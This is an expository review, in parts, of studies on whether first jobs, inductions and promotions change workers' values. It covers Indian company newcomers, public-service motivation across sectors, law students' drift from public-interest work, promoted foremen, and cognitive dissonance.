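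The engineers took their second survey after a month of mostly classroom training, with talks by senior managers and group games meant to highlight the company's values. The bank's recruits, who had postgraduate training in management, took theirs after 18 months, nearly all spent in ordinary jobs. The car maker's newcomers took their second survey seven months after their first, while they were in on-the-job training.

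| Company | Time between surveys | People analysed | Change in self-transcendence | Change in self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering company | 1 month | 224 | −0.08 (−0.24) | +0.21 (+0.31) |
| Bank | 18 months | 59 | −0.15 (−0.50) | −0.04 (−0.06), not significant |
| Car maker | 7 months | 100 | −0.05 (−0.28) | +0.05 (+0.17), not significant |

The figures in brackets are the changes divided by the standard deviation of the first scores. They are better than the raw changes for comparing the groups, because the engineers and bankers rated items on a six-point scale, whereas the car maker's recruits picked the most and least important values from sets. Mulla and Krishnan give the engineering sample as 244, but the 189 men and 35 women they describe add up to 224, the number in their results.

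In these figures, self-transcendence fell at all three companies. A drop of 0.24 standard deviations would take a newcomer from the middle of the first-day scores to about the 41st percentile. The shift is modest, though it happened quickly, within a single month. A study as small as the one of the 39 English police trainees would probably have missed it. Self-enhancement rose significantly only at the engineering company, where nearly all of the rise came from power (+0.31) and achievement stayed level.

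Universalism, the value that makes the pump engineer care about patients she will never meet, fell at both the engineering company and the car maker. Benevolence did not change significantly at either.

### Problems with the bank's scores and the engineers'

The bank result is the largest and covers the longest period, but the published scores are odd. Mulla and Krishnan subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, as is usual with Schwartz's questionnaires, so when some values fall, others should rise. At the bank, nine of the ten values fell and the tenth, tradition, rose by only 0.04. The average of the ten published scores dropped from 0.20 to 0.01, whereas it stayed at 0.02 at the engineering company and rose from 0.01 to 0.02 at the car maker.

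The most likely explanation is some difference in how Mulla and Krishnan scored the bank's two surveys. Relative to the average of all ten values at the same date, benevolence fell by about 0.1, universalism rose by about 0.1, and self-transcendence as a whole hardly moved. In the bankers' average ranking, benevolence came first and power last both times, and only security and hedonism changed places, swapping third and fourth. Since values are priorities, the bankers' values appear to have been stable over the 18 months.

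A different problem with the engineers' scores is that their answers were less spread out the second time, on all ten values. This could happen if every newcomer kept the same priorities but marked them less sharply, so that each score ended up, for example, a quarter closer to zero.

| | First survey | A quarter closer to zero | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −1.23 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
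| Self-enhancement | −0.73 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | −0.53 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Security | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

The first five rows fit almost exactly. People answering the same 57 items for the second time in a month, perhaps with less care, could produce most of the apparent move from concern for others towards power, though this doesn't prove that they did. A real loss of idealism would also lower the high scores for self-transcendence and raise the low scores for power, but there is no obvious reason for it to move tradition and security towards zero by the same proportion.

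The changes in hedonism and conformity do not fit the pattern, so they are more likely to be real. Among the car maker's recruits, hedonism also rose by 0.12 and conformity fell by 0.13, and the English psychology students in Bardi's study changed in the same directions over two years. People in their early twenties seem to value pleasure more and conformity less over time, whether or not they have joined a company.

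### Whether the employer caused the change

There was no comparison group for any of the three Indian companies. Mulla and Krishnan note that Indian parents usually pay for their children's education and may choose their careers and even their spouses, so a first job brings social and financial independence that most graduates have never had. A graduate who started work at a school or a charity would have gained much the same independence, so the changes need not have come from working for a business.

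The setting may also have affected the answers. The newcomers completed the first survey on paper, on or just after their first day. At the engineering company and the bank, they did so in front of a researcher whom their new employer had let in. Some of them may have described themselves as a little kinder and less ambitious than they were. A month later, they knew that the survey had no consequences for them and may have answered more candidly. The bank's recruits took the second survey online, which could also have changed how they presented themselves.

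Many people were missing from the second survey. Of the bank's 160 newcomers, 77 left within 18 months. Of the 83 who remained, 59 replied, so the results cover 37% of the people who started. At the car maker, 203 people answered on joining, but Mulla and Krishnan could match only 100 of them to a second response.

Mulla and Krishnan compared the people who left the bank with those who stayed, which few studies of this kind do. The leavers had begun with higher scores for openness to change and lower scores for conservation. Departures alone therefore made the bank's workforce more cautious and conventional, as Schneider's model predicts. Mulla and Krishnan mention no such difference in self-transcendence, so there is no sign that the bank was losing its most public-spirited recruits. They had only first-day scores for the leavers, so they could not tell whether these recruits' values had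 changed before they left.

The engineering result also seems to conflict with Cable and Parsons, who found no link between formal group training and changes in values, since such training was almost all the engineers had done. Both findings could hold, because Cable and Parsons looked at whether recruits moved towards their own firm's values, while Mulla and Krishnan looked at whether they moved towards self-interest. The engineering company might have spent the month praising teamwork and service while its recruits became more interested in power for some other reason. Mulla and Krishnan suspect a "hidden curriculum", in which newcomers learn more from the behaviour of successful colleagues than from the official lessons. They did not observe that behaviour, and the bank's recruits, who had 18 months to learn from successful colleagues, came to value achievement less.

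### Supervisors

At the car maker, Mulla and Krishnan also asked about supervisors, using a 30-item questionnaire on transformational leadership. A transformational leader sets a moral example, inspires people with a common goal, encourages them to think and pays attention to them individually. The opposite is a relationship based mainly on exchanging work for pay and promotion.

Newcomers whose supervisors scored higher on this measure of leadership later had more concern for others (self-transcendence) and less for their own success (self-enhancement), after Mulla and Krishnan controlled for gender and values on joining. For each standard deviation of leadership, self-transcendence was 0.23 standard deviations higher and self-enhancement 0.23 lower. The effect on self-transcendence is about 0.04 points, nearly as large as the average fall of 0.05. A newcomer whose supervisor scored one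 standard deviation above average would therefore have lost about 0.01 points of self-transcendence, and one whose supervisor was equally far below average would have lost about 0.09.

If this effect is causal, recruits' first boss affects their values about as much as joining the company does. One newcomer complained that the company had allocated people to departments at random. If true, this would strengthen the case for a causal effect, because recruits could not have sought out managers who resembled them. Mulla and Krishnan measured supervisors' leadership at only one of the three companies, so they go too far in concluding that every kind of socialisation they studied reduced self-transcendence unless the supervisor led in this way.

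They also considered whether newcomers with good experiences simply thought better of their bosses. They asked for one positive and one negative incident from the first months, and saw no real difference between the incidents from newcomers whose self-transcendence (concern for others) had risen and those from newcomers whose self-transcendence had fallen. But complaints about career opportunities made up 15 of the 45 negative incidents in the group whose concern for others had fallen, against 5 of 47 in the group whose concern had risen. With a dozen categories to compare, that gap might be chance. Alternatively, people who felt blocked at work may have begun to think more about their own prospects, as Schwartz's account of power would suggest. In that case, the fall in concern for others would come from disappointment rather than from anything the company taught.

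Mulla and Krishnan also tested more directly whether the newcomers were taking on the company's values, by correlating each newcomer's ten value scores with their supervisor's in 64 pairs. The average correlation did not change significantly over the seven months, so any change in the newcomers' values did not bring them measurably closer to their supervisors' on average. Newcomers with transformational supervisors had values somewhat closer to their supervisors' at the end, but adding leadership to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 30% to 33%.

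### Later in the first job

Newcomers might change in their first few months and then settle. Van Vianen and Prins's *Changes in Newcomers' Person–Climate Fit following the First Stage of Socialization* (1997) begins at the point where most of the other studies ended. They questioned 108 people eight to ten months after they had joined an organisation and followed them over the 18 months after the first period of socialisation. Both times, people described the work climate they would prefer and the one they thought they had, on seven dimensions such as risk orientation and work pressure.

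Van Vianen and Prins looked for three kinds of change. In an alpha change, a person's true position on the scale moves. In a beta change, the person stretches or shrinks the scale, as the pump engineer did when she rated her own helpfulness more strictly. In a gamma change, the person's understanding of what is being measured changes. They found none of these in the group as a whole. Alpha changes occurred only among people who had changed jobs, and these people also became more satisfied with their work.

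Newcomers may have finished adapting before the first questionnaire or never adapted at all, and this null result fits both explanations equally well. It also concerns people's preferences about their workplace, which are closer to attitudes than to values. The results for people who left the organisation again point towards attrition. At the first survey, they already had stronger intentions to leave than those who stayed, and larger gaps between the risk orientation and work pressure they wanted and what they saw around them. They responded to the poor match by moving to another employer, and there is no sign that those who stayed changed what they wanted.

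### An hour of induction at a call centre

All the evidence on induction so far is correlational, but Cable, Gino and Staats ran an experiment at Wipro BPO, an Indian outsourcing company whose agents answer telephone and chat enquiries from other firms' customers. Turnover in Indian call centres was 50% to 70% a year. The work is stressful, and employers often expect agents to adopt a Western accent and manner.

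Cable and colleagues varied one hour of the first day for agents who joined Wipro between November 2010 and January 2011. In the individual version, a senior leader talked about opportunities for self-expression at Wipro. The agents did a short decision exercise and wrote answers to questions such as "What three words best describe you as an individual?" They then introduced themselves to their future work group by describing themselves at their best. In the company version, a leader and a star performer praised Wipro and its values, and the agents wrote about and discussed what made them proud to belong to the company. Agents in both versions got two sweatshirts and a badge, which had the agent's name on them in the individual version and the company's name in the company version. A control group had only the usual induction, which focused on skills.

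| | Individual identity | Company identity | Usual induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 96 | 101 | 408 |
| Turnover after about seven months, relative to the individual version | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.47 |

After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, experience, location and the customer served, the rate at which agents left was 91% higher in the company version than in the individual version, and 116% higher with the usual induction than in the individual version. The difference between the company version and the usual induction was not statistically significant. On the one customer account with satisfaction scores, the individual version scored significantly higher than the usual induction, but not significantly higher than the company version.

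These are large effects for an hour's work, but the statistical evidence for them is weaker than the number of agents suggests. Wipro takes on agents in batches of 15 to 25, and the researchers assigned whole batches, so each special version reached perhaps half a dozen batches. One good trainer or a few close friends in a batch could have shifted the result. Cable and colleagues tried to allow for similarities among agents serving the same customer, but there were only four customers, too few for that correction to be reliable.

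They repeated the comparison with 175 students who joined a research team for a paid session and could return the next day. Students in the individual version were more engaged, made fewer errors and were more likely to come back. This laboratory result deserves little weight for now. On Many Co-Authors' web page *Breaking Them In Or Eliciting Their Best?*, Cable and Staats, Francesca Gino's co-authors on the paper, both report that she was involved in collecting the laboratory data and that they never had the raw files. Staats led the collection of the Wipro data, and both say that Gino was not involved in it. Cable writes that they still hold those data and have reproduced the results.

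Neither experiment measured values. An agent who stays may have come to share Wipro's values, or she may like her colleagues or feel that she can be herself at work. Cable and colleagues expected induction that emphasises the company to change newcomers' values more than induction that emphasises the individual. They cite Cable and Parsons in support but did not test the idea at Wipro. If they are right, the induction that best retained staff was also the least likely to change their values.

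The experiment shows that an employer may be able to affect who leaves without changing anyone's mind. Cable and colleagues suggest that firms could use this to avoid filling up with people who think alike, because newcomers who feel free to be themselves may stay even when their values differ from the firm's. This kind of induction might encourage someone like the pump engineer to raise objections she would otherwise have kept to herself. But it might also make her comfortable enough to stay at a company she would otherwise have left because of its decisions, which would give her colleagues and supervisor more time to influence her.

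## Health workers and law students who choose between public and private employers

The newcomers at the three Indian companies all joined businesses, so we can't tell from their answers whether a school or a hospital would have changed them just as much. A fair test needs people with the same training who join both commercial and public organisations, and a record of their values beforehand. Researchers can then estimate the commercial employer's effect by subtracting the change among people who join public organisations from the change among those who join commercial ones, the same method Girardi and colleagues used for economics courses.

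Researchers in public administration have come closest to this test, because they want to know why government employees tend to be more public-spirited than other people. They measure public service motivation, the drive to help others and contribute to society through one's work. *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation* (Kjeldsen, 2012) describes the most widely used questionnaire, in which people rate statements about the public interest, policy making, compassion and self-sacrifice. The total score overlaps with Schwartz's values of benevolence and universalism, but it measures something narrower than a value. A nurse whose managers ignore her ideas may lose interest in policy making without caring any less about sick people.

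### Danish physiotherapists

Danish physiotherapists are an unusually good group for testing whether employees' values change after they join an employer, because they divide almost equally between public and private employers and do much the same work in both. The government also orders and subsidises most of that work in both sectors. Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, surveyed physiotherapy students before and after they started their first job. They tried to reach every student in the relevant year, and the surveys were one to two years apart.

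Physiotherapy students with more public service motivation were no more likely than their classmates to prefer public employers or to end up working for one. After the students started work, their motivation fell by 5% of the scale in public jobs and 7% in private ones (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2022, *Public service motivation and sectoral employment in Russia*). The effect of private employers was therefore a fall of 2% of the scale, and about 70% of the fall among physiotherapists who went private would have happened in a public job too.

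If the Danes' answers varied about as much as those of the Russian students whom Gans-Morse and colleagues studied, these falls are between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is larger than the shifts at the Indian engineering company. The extra fall in private jobs is much smaller.

Motivation did not predict which sector students chose, so the two groups began at about the same level, and regression towards the mean should have lowered both about equally. But the students chose their jobs, and some might have picked a private clinic because their interest in public service was already fading.

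The subsidies also matter, because a private clinic that gets most of its work from the government is under less commercial pressure than a company that sells infusion pumps. A more commercial employer might have a larger effect, but the effect may not last. *Does Ownership Matter?*, by Andersen, Pallesen and Pedersen, compared Danish physiotherapists who did the same tasks in the two sectors and found no difference in their general level of public service motivation. If private clinics permanently lowered it, there should have been a gap between physiotherapists already working in the two sectors. Perhaps the gap closes after the first year or two, or perhaps an effect of 2% of the scale is too small for such a comparison to detect.

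### Social workers and the pity argument

In her dissertation, Kjeldsen also followed Danish social work students into their first jobs, and for this group she examined the components of public service motivation separately. Compassion fell substantially, commitment to the public interest hardly changed, and attraction to policy making rose. Compassion fell less among those who joined public employers, though Kjeldsen warns that few of the social workers had taken private jobs.

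She interviewed 16 of them as students and again once they were working. One had believed as a student that everybody deserves help, but after seven months of handling cases for a local authority, she distinguished sharply between clients who wanted to do something for themselves and clients who wanted things done for them. Others had come to suspect some clients of exaggerating their illnesses to get benefits. New computer systems, tight budgets and heavy caseloads also limited their time, and some phoned people they would once have visited at home.

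These interviews suggest that at least part of the fall came from new beliefs about clients. A social worker who thinks a client is lying can refuse him money and still care as much as ever about people who are truly ill. But she may well rate statements about compassion lower, and the questionnaire can't show why.

Seven of the social workers in public jobs said that colleagues and managers had taught them straight away not to use "the pity argument", which means pleading for a client out of pity. One of them now accepted that clients who were able to work had to work. Another said that she could no longer say she pitied somebody and had to describe objectively why the person needed help. Kjeldsen treats both accounts as socialisation away from compassion and towards fair procedure and a balance of interests. But only the first woman clearly describes a change of mind, because the second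 could use her new way of arguing to get help for the same people she had pitied before.

The employers who taught this lesson were public, with budgets to keep to and rules to apply but no investors. A critic who heard the same talk at a private insurer would probably blame the profit motive.

Only two of the social workers Kjeldsen interviewed had gone to private employers, and each was the only social worker in a small organisation. They got less guidance than the others, but their managers told them to give high priority to satisfying clients. In a related study by Kjeldsen, a nurse at a private hospital said that satisfied patients were "our entire means of existence". A commercial employer can therefore have its own reasons to want caring staff, but its interest covers only people who bring in money, so it resembles benevolence towards one's own clients more than universalism.

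Kjeldsen suggests that new public employees kept more of their compassion because their team managers helped them through hard decisions, while those in private jobs had to learn by trial and error. This explanation is little more than a guess, because one side of the comparison had only two people. It fits a small interview study by Schott, Steen and Van Kleef (2019), who followed new veterinary inspectors at the Dutch food safety authority. The inspectors also lost public service motivation, but Schott and colleagues linked the loss to unclear expectations of the job and to how individuals coped, rather than to a shock that all newcomers experience. If that is right, an employer could prevent some of the loss by telling applicants honestly what the work is like.

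### Moscow and Korea

Gans-Morse and colleagues ran a similar study in Russia, where they thought corruption might lead public-spirited students to avoid government jobs or lose their ideals in them. They surveyed 804 social science students at an elite Moscow university in 2016 and measured the graduates' public service motivation again in 2019.

Motivation rose in both sectors, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale among 35 public employees and by 0.10 among 188 private ones. By 2019, the public employees scored 0.22 points higher than the private ones, but they had already scored 0.16 points higher as students, so about three-quarters of the final gap existed before anyone started work.

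| | Danish physiotherapists | Moscow graduates | Korean national cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did motivation predict the sector people joined? | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Change in public jobs | −5% of the scale | +3% | Fell |
| Change in private jobs | −7% of the scale | +2% | Fell |
| Difference between the changes | Significant | Not significant | Gap between sectors stayed the same |

The Moscow result does not rule out an effect as large as the Danish one, which would be about 0.10 points on the same scale. The difference between the two sectors' changes in Moscow was 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are consistent with anything from a private-sector advantage of 0.15 to a public-sector advantage of 0.25.

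The rise itself is also open to question. Of an estimated 596 students who had graduated by 2019, only 223 (37%) are in the comparison between sectors. Gans-Morse and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for people who had dropped out of the study, and little changed, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had recorded. Losses on this scale are common. *Evolving Motivation in Public Service*, an Israeli study of students entering work, began with 2,799 people and ended with 558. The Moscow students may also have given less thought to the follow-up, which took one to three minutes, than to the original survey, which took a median of 37 minutes because it included games for money.

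Some of the rise may have happened at university. Students who were in their second year in 2016 had worked for a year at most by 2019, so they spent most of the time between their two surveys studying. However, motivation tended to rise more among private employees who had worked longer, though the evidence for that is not strong.

*Public Service Motivation and Public Sector Employment in Korea* used a nationally representative cohort, surveyed every two years. Job seekers with high motivation were more likely to enter the public sector. Motivation then fell whatever kind of job people took, and the gap between sectors did not change during the early years of work. The Danish and Korean studies both found that idealism falls after people start work. The Korean and Russian studies both found that private employers don't noticeably widen the gap, and none of the three studies shows a large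 effect of private employment.

### Wanting pay and security

Choi and Chung (2017), in *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values*, examined whether people keep their concern for others through a first job while coming to care more about money. They used a national longitudinal survey of high-school students to study work values, meaning what people want from a job. They compared people who joined public schools and other public organisations with people who joined private ones.

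Work values hardly predicted who would be employed in public schools. After starting work, people in both public and private organisations generally became more likely to care about pay and job security, though other changes in their values differed between the two sectors.

A wish for better pay is weak evidence that someone has lost their ideals. A 17-year-old who lives with her parents can easily say that money doesn't matter, but at 25 she may have rent and a child to pay for. Her priorities may be the same as before, even though her expenses have grown. Or her values may really have changed, which would fit Schwartz's view of security.

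Holt (2018), in *For Those Who Care*, seems to contradict Choi and Chung about selection. In a nationally representative cohort of American high school seniors, he found that those with more public-spirited values were more likely to later work for government or nonprofit organisations. But Holt compared whole sectors, while Choi and Chung asked who would work in public schools. He also found that the same values predicted which subjects students chose at college, and that these subjects tended to lead to jobs in particular sectors.

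This helps to explain the Danish null result. People who become physiotherapists have already chosen to help others, so the sorting that Holt describes may be largely over before they pick a clinic. A commercial employer that recruits from caring professions could therefore hire people as idealistic as those in public hospitals. Physiotherapists are a better model than business students for the engineer who joins a pump company to help patients, because most business students already had the values that their courses rewarded.

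### Law students who set out to do good

Many American law students start out saying they want to do public-interest work, such as legal aid, and then join firms that represent corporations. In *How Does Law School Matter in the Pursuit of Public Interest Careers?*, Cummings credits Robert Granfield with naming this "public interest drift."

An older explanation is that law school changes students' values. In a review for Jotwell, a website on which legal scholars recommend recent work, Cummings summarises Duncan Kennedy's version, from a well-known polemic. In Kennedy's account, first-year students learn to defer to the professor and that there is no right or wrong, only arguments to make. They leave as hired guns, ready to represent anyone. If Kennedy was right, the students' values change before they join an employer.

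*Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger et al., 1996) followed up the University of Wisconsin Law School's class of 1976. More than half of the respondents had been interested in public-interest law before starting law school, but only 13% took a job in legal aid, as a public defender or with a nonprofit organisation. Even if everyone in that 13% had been interested from the start, only about a quarter of the interested students took such jobs.

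Students can be interested in a kind of law without being committed to it, however. A student could be somewhat interested in legal aid and in three other kinds of law, and lose nothing he cared about by choosing one of the others. Among students who had been interested, the best predictors of taking such a job were political orientation and taking part in a social action law programme. Political orientation is close to a value and probably differed between students before they arrived. Students who joined the programme may also have been more committed already, though the programme could have introduced them to employers too. Both predictors fit the view that the students who took these jobs had cared more to begin with.

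Sheldon and Krieger examined values directly in *Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?* (2004). Law students started out happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but their well-being had fallen sharply by the end of the first year. Interest and enjoyment also became less common reasons for studying. As their well-being fell, students came to value serving the community less and their appearance more.

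This is the best evidence here that ideals themselves change in law school, but it is hard to interpret. Students who come to value service less may become unhappy because they are working for things that don't satisfy them. Or students who are already miserable and exhausted may rate nearly every worthy aim lower until they recover. The comparison with undergraduates covered well-being, not values, so it can't show whether other people of the same age also came to care less about service that year.

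Bliss (2018), in *From Idealists to Hired Guns?*, examined whether students drift away from public-interest work as much as surveys suggest. Some sceptics think new students exaggerate their public-interest plans to look like do-gooders. Bliss spent five years using several methods to study students at elite law schools who had said at the start that they preferred public-interest jobs but were pursuing large firms by their second year. According to *Professional Identity Formation*, a summary of a talk by Bliss from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, the claim that classes turn students away from public-interest work has rested mostly on anecdotes and polemics. Cummings thinks Bliss's work overturns the conventional account.

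Among other things, Bliss recommends encouraging graduates who start at private firms to include the civic and ethical contributions of law-firm practice in their idea of the public interest. Some graduates may be right to do so. But a lawyer who takes this advice could honestly report the same commitment to the public interest at 30 as at 22 while having a quite different job in mind. Van Vianen and Prins would call this a gamma change, because she now understands the question differently. Such a change can hide a real loss of ideals, or it can look like hypocrisy to a former classmate when the lawyer has only changed her mind about where she can do the most good.

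### Debt, scarce jobs and early offers

A law student can also choose a private firm without giving up her ideals. Newman and Copeland (2023) list higher pay, financial security and the need to pay off law-school loans among the reasons students turn away from public-interest work. Public-interest jobs may be hard to get or carry less prestige. Large firms have long recruited students around the start of their second year for summer jobs that usually lead to permanent offers, while many public-interest employers hire later. A nervous student with loans may accept a firm's offer rather than wait 18 months for a public-interest offer that might not come.

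Harvard Law School provides a partial test of the debt explanation. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Purpose of Harvard Law School* (2016), students there have generous loan forgiveness, public-interest career advice and funding for legal-aid work after graduation. Yet a student columnist in The Harvard Crimson wrote in 2023 that about 10.1% of graduates in the previous three years had taken public-interest jobs. Debt alone is therefore unlikely to explain the choice at Harvard, but salaries still could, because loan forgiveness doesn't close the pay gap between legal-aid and corporate lawyers.

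The Flaw's *Pushed Away from Public Interest* argues that a shortage of jobs doesn't explain why more Harvard law graduates don't go into public-interest work. Excluding those who went to work for judges, 37% of Northeastern's law graduates in 2015 and 75% of the City University of New York's took public-interest jobs. If those graduates could find such work, Harvard's presumably could. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because students who want to do public-interest work may choose those schools for that reason, and the jobs may be in places or organisations that Harvard students don't consider. The article also says that a prestigious public defender's office advertised an unpaid summer internship, which a student without savings could hardly accept, whatever her values.

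Lawyers' later jobs are better evidence of their ideals than their first jobs. A lawyer who joined a firm because of loans or an early offer should act on her original motives once she is free to move, unless the firm or law school has changed her values. Holt recounts a study by Wright and Christensen in which lawyers who had gone into law to serve the public were somewhat more likely than others to start in the public sector, but the difference was statistically significant only later in their careers. This supports the idea that many had postponed their plans. The evidence is limited because, as Gans-Morse and colleagues note, Wright and Christensen measured motivation only after the lawyers had started work. A lawyer who already wanted a government post might remember her original reasons as nobler than they were.

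German data on people in all kinds of work support the same conclusion. *Sector switchers, what drives you?* (Henninger and Vogel, 2025) examined more than 7,000 changes of employer and compared people who moved from a private employer to a public one with people who moved between private employers. Of the values studied, only concern for society as a whole was linked to moving into the public sector. Some people evidently keep that concern through years in business and eventually act on it by changing sector.

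### If any first job lowers idealism

Suppose the Danish pattern holds generally, and the pump engineer's idealism falls by 7% of the scale in her first two years. It would have fallen by 5% if she had joined a public hospital, so most of the change came with starting work, not with the company's need to make money. Blaming commercial employers in particular would require evidence that she had changed more than similar people who went to work for hospitals or charities.

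The fall can still do harm. If compassion affects how carefully an engineer tests a pump, patients are worse off whether she lost it because of a sales target or a broken ticketing system. But the remedy depends on the cause. Turning the company into a charity would do little about the part of the fall that comes from unrealistic expectations, while describing the job frankly before she accepts it might do more.

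It is also too early to say that every first employer has this effect. Motivation rose in Moscow. Gans-Morse and colleagues describe a study by Ward in which participants in AmeriCorps, an American national service programme, rose in important parts of public service motivation relative to a control group. Their motivation fell over the next seven years, but more slowly than non-participants' did. An organisation with a strong public purpose may therefore raise idealism for a time, and some of the later decline happens to young people whether or not they joined.

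Part of the fall that researchers attribute to a first job may come from leaving university or getting older. Comparing public with private employees removes these influences from the difference between the two groups, but it can't show how much of the fall they share is due to work. To measure that, researchers would also need people of the same age who had not yet started a job. The Moscow panel included 48 people who were not employed, mostly because they had gone on to further study, but Gans-Morse and colleagues left them out of their comparison of sectors.

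If starting work itself lowers idealism, a recruit's age and experience affect what can be concluded when her idealism falls. A new graduate who becomes less idealistic at a commercial company might have done so in any job. Someone who joins after ten years at a hospital has already dealt with budgets and difficult clients, so a similar fall would be better evidence that the new employer caused it.

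## Factory workers promoted to foreman or elected union steward

A worker promoted to foreman at his own plant changes far less of his life than a graduate starting a first job. He keeps his employer and usually his home and friends, and he has been used to working life for years. If his opinions shift after the promotion, the new role explains the shift better than growing up or leaving university does. Lieberman (1956), in *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants*, treated such promotions as a natural experiment, in which ordinary events rather than the researcher determine who gets the treatment.

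Some of the workers became foremen and others became union stewards. A foreman represents management on the shop floor, and a steward represents the union. Barrett writes in *Contacts and Conflicts Between Foreman and Steward* that the two deal with each other over grievances about what the contract means, as well as over other matters. Former coworkers may therefore argue opposite sides of a case. Comparing the two groups can help distinguish between two explanations for changes in their values. If promotion simply flattered people into thinking better of the company, both groups would warm to management, but if people take on the outlook of their role, their views of it should diverge.

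### Before and after promotion

Sengpiehl (1961) summarises Lieberman's findings in *Organization Change*, a survey of research on how organisations change their members. Lieberman measured workers' attitudes before and after they became foremen or stewards. He expected their attitudes to shift to suit the new position, and expected foremen to change more because a foreman's job is permanent, while a steward does union work part-time. The foremen did change more, and in the expected direction. The stewards' changes were statistically inconclusive. Workers who later returned to their former jobs lost the attitudes they had acquired on promotion.

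Lieberman surveyed the workers before the promotions, so the foremen's shift cannot simply mean that management promoted workers who were already friendly to it. Selection could still play a part, since a manager might notice a worker whose opinions are already shifting and promote him for it. Events in the plant between the two surveys, such as a strike or a pay rise, cannot easily explain why one group changed more than the other, because they would tend to move foremen's and stewards' views of management in the same direction.

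The results for stewards are harder to interpret. They were inconclusive, which doesn't show that the stewards' attitudes stayed the same. Lieberman's reason for expecting a small change is plausible, because a steward who spends most of the week at his old machine has less time to see the plant differently. Any change may also be small because workers probably elect someone who already believes strongly in the union. Bardi and colleagues suggested something similar about police trainees, whose values already suited the job. But management presumably also picks foremen who suit the job, and the foremen's attitudes still shifted.

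### Back to the ranks

Foremen who returned to the shop floor lost the opinions they had adopted after promotion, which suggests that those opinions depended on the job rather than on a lasting change in character. This also makes selection a less likely explanation, because a worker who was drifting towards management's side for reasons of his own should have kept drifting after he stopped being a foreman.

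Resentment could also explain why demoted foremen thought worse of management. A man who resents his demotion will think worse of management whether or not being a foreman had ever made him think better of it. Comparing these men with former stewards could in principle settle this, since a steward who returns to ordinary work has no new reason to resent management. If he also became less committed to the union's view, resentment of management could not be the cause. But the stewards' attitudes had not clearly changed when they took the role, so there was little change to reverse.

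Small samples are also a problem for any study of this kind, because few workers in a plant are promoted and fewer still return to their old jobs. With ten such people, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the average shift were about as large as the spread of individual shifts. A group that small could keep a fifth of its new attitudes without the study detecting it. It is therefore safer to conclude that the foremen lost most of their new attitudes than that they lost all of them.

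The foremen may also have been complying, without ever believing what they said in the survey. Kelman (1980), in *The Role of Action in Attitude Change*, describes a view adopted through compliance as little more than a tendency to give a certain answer, and one adopted through identification as a real attitude that works mainly as part of a role. Either would disappear when a foreman went back to his machine, so we can't tell from the reversal which one the foremen had.

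Kelman's account of attitudes also explains how someone could change his views twice in a few years without being a hypocrite. He treats an attitude as a range of positions that a person finds acceptable, with one usual position within it. Positions near the edges may stay hidden for years because nothing calls for them. In his work on the Arab-Israeli conflict, he was struck by how often the same person held contradictory attitudes that emerged in different circumstances. A factory worker may likewise always have thought both that the bosses push too hard and that some of his workmates are idle. Promotion gives him daily reasons to think about the idleness, and demotion does the same for the pushing. On a questionnaire that reports only his average score, this shift in attention looks like a change of mind.

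Some people do continue to act out a role after they have left it. *The Role and the Person* lists three signs that a person has merged with a role: they carry it into situations where it doesn't belong, cling to it when better roles are available, and acquire its attitudes. Lieberman's foremen acquired the attitudes but lost them when they became workers again, so they seem not to have merged very fully with the role. Twenty years as a foreman might have a more lasting effect than a brief spell.

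A former foreman who goes back to complaining about management was not necessarily pretending while he was a foreman. His opinion then was as good a guide to how he would act in that job as his present opinion is to how he would act now. This affects how much weight to put on what former employees say. Someone who criticises a company after leaving it, as some people have after leaving AI developers, may have disagreed all along and kept quiet, but her views may also have changed after she left.

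Lieberman's study also concerns attitudes, not values. A new foreman who sees how many orders the plant is losing may decide that management was right to speed up the line, without caring any less about the men he used to work beside. Self-interest can also change attitudes without changing values. Sengpiehl describes a study of steelworkers by Olive Banks in which unskilled workers disliked technical change most, while skilled workers and managers, whom it threatened least, favoured it. A labourer who became a manager could come to welcome new machinery just because it no longer threatened his job. The quick reversal in Lieberman's study also suggests that attitudes changed rather than values, since adults' values usually change slowly.

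### Saying and believing

Foremen spend much of their time explaining and defending management's decisions, some of which they must privately think are mistakes. One theory of why their values change is that people come to believe what their role has them say. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory since the 1950s. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, describe experiments by Janis and King in which people had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' private opinions moved towards that view, and did so more than the opinions of people who took a more passive part.

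Festinger explained such results with his theory of cognitive dissonance. When two of a person's thoughts conflict, such as "I think this is dull" and "I have just said it is interesting", the conflict is unpleasant, and she tries to get rid of it. She can't take back what she said, but she can decide that the thing was fairly interesting.

The theory predicts, oddly, that offering people less money to say something untrue will change their opinion more. Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a boring task, then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to say that it had been enjoyable. $20 was a lot of money in 1959 and gave people an obvious reason for having said something untrue, so they had less conflict to resolve. *The effects of behaviour on attitudes* (2011), a post on a psychology blog, reports that people offered $1 afterwards liked the task more than people offered $20 did, and more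 than a control group who had not been asked to say anything.

The psychologist Daryl Bem explained the same result without assuming that people feel any discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done. A woman paid $1 to praise a task concludes that she must have liked it somewhat, while one paid $20 concludes that she did it for the money.

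Under either theory, a well-paid foreman is unlikely to change his mind. He knows that he defends the company's decisions because it pays him to and because he would lose his job if he refused. By this reasoning, the employees most likely to change their minds are those who could have refused and had little to gain by agreeing, such as a volunteer at a charity or an engineer who speaks up for a product as a favour to a colleague.

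Dissonance also need not change a person's values, or even their attitude towards what they have done. *FORRT's Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of Paul, who eats meat although it conflicts with his values. He might relieve his discomfort by persuading himself that "ethical meat" does animals no real harm. He would then care about animals as much as before but have a more convenient belief about farms. The pump engineer could do the same by deciding that the fault in the pump will never matter in practice.

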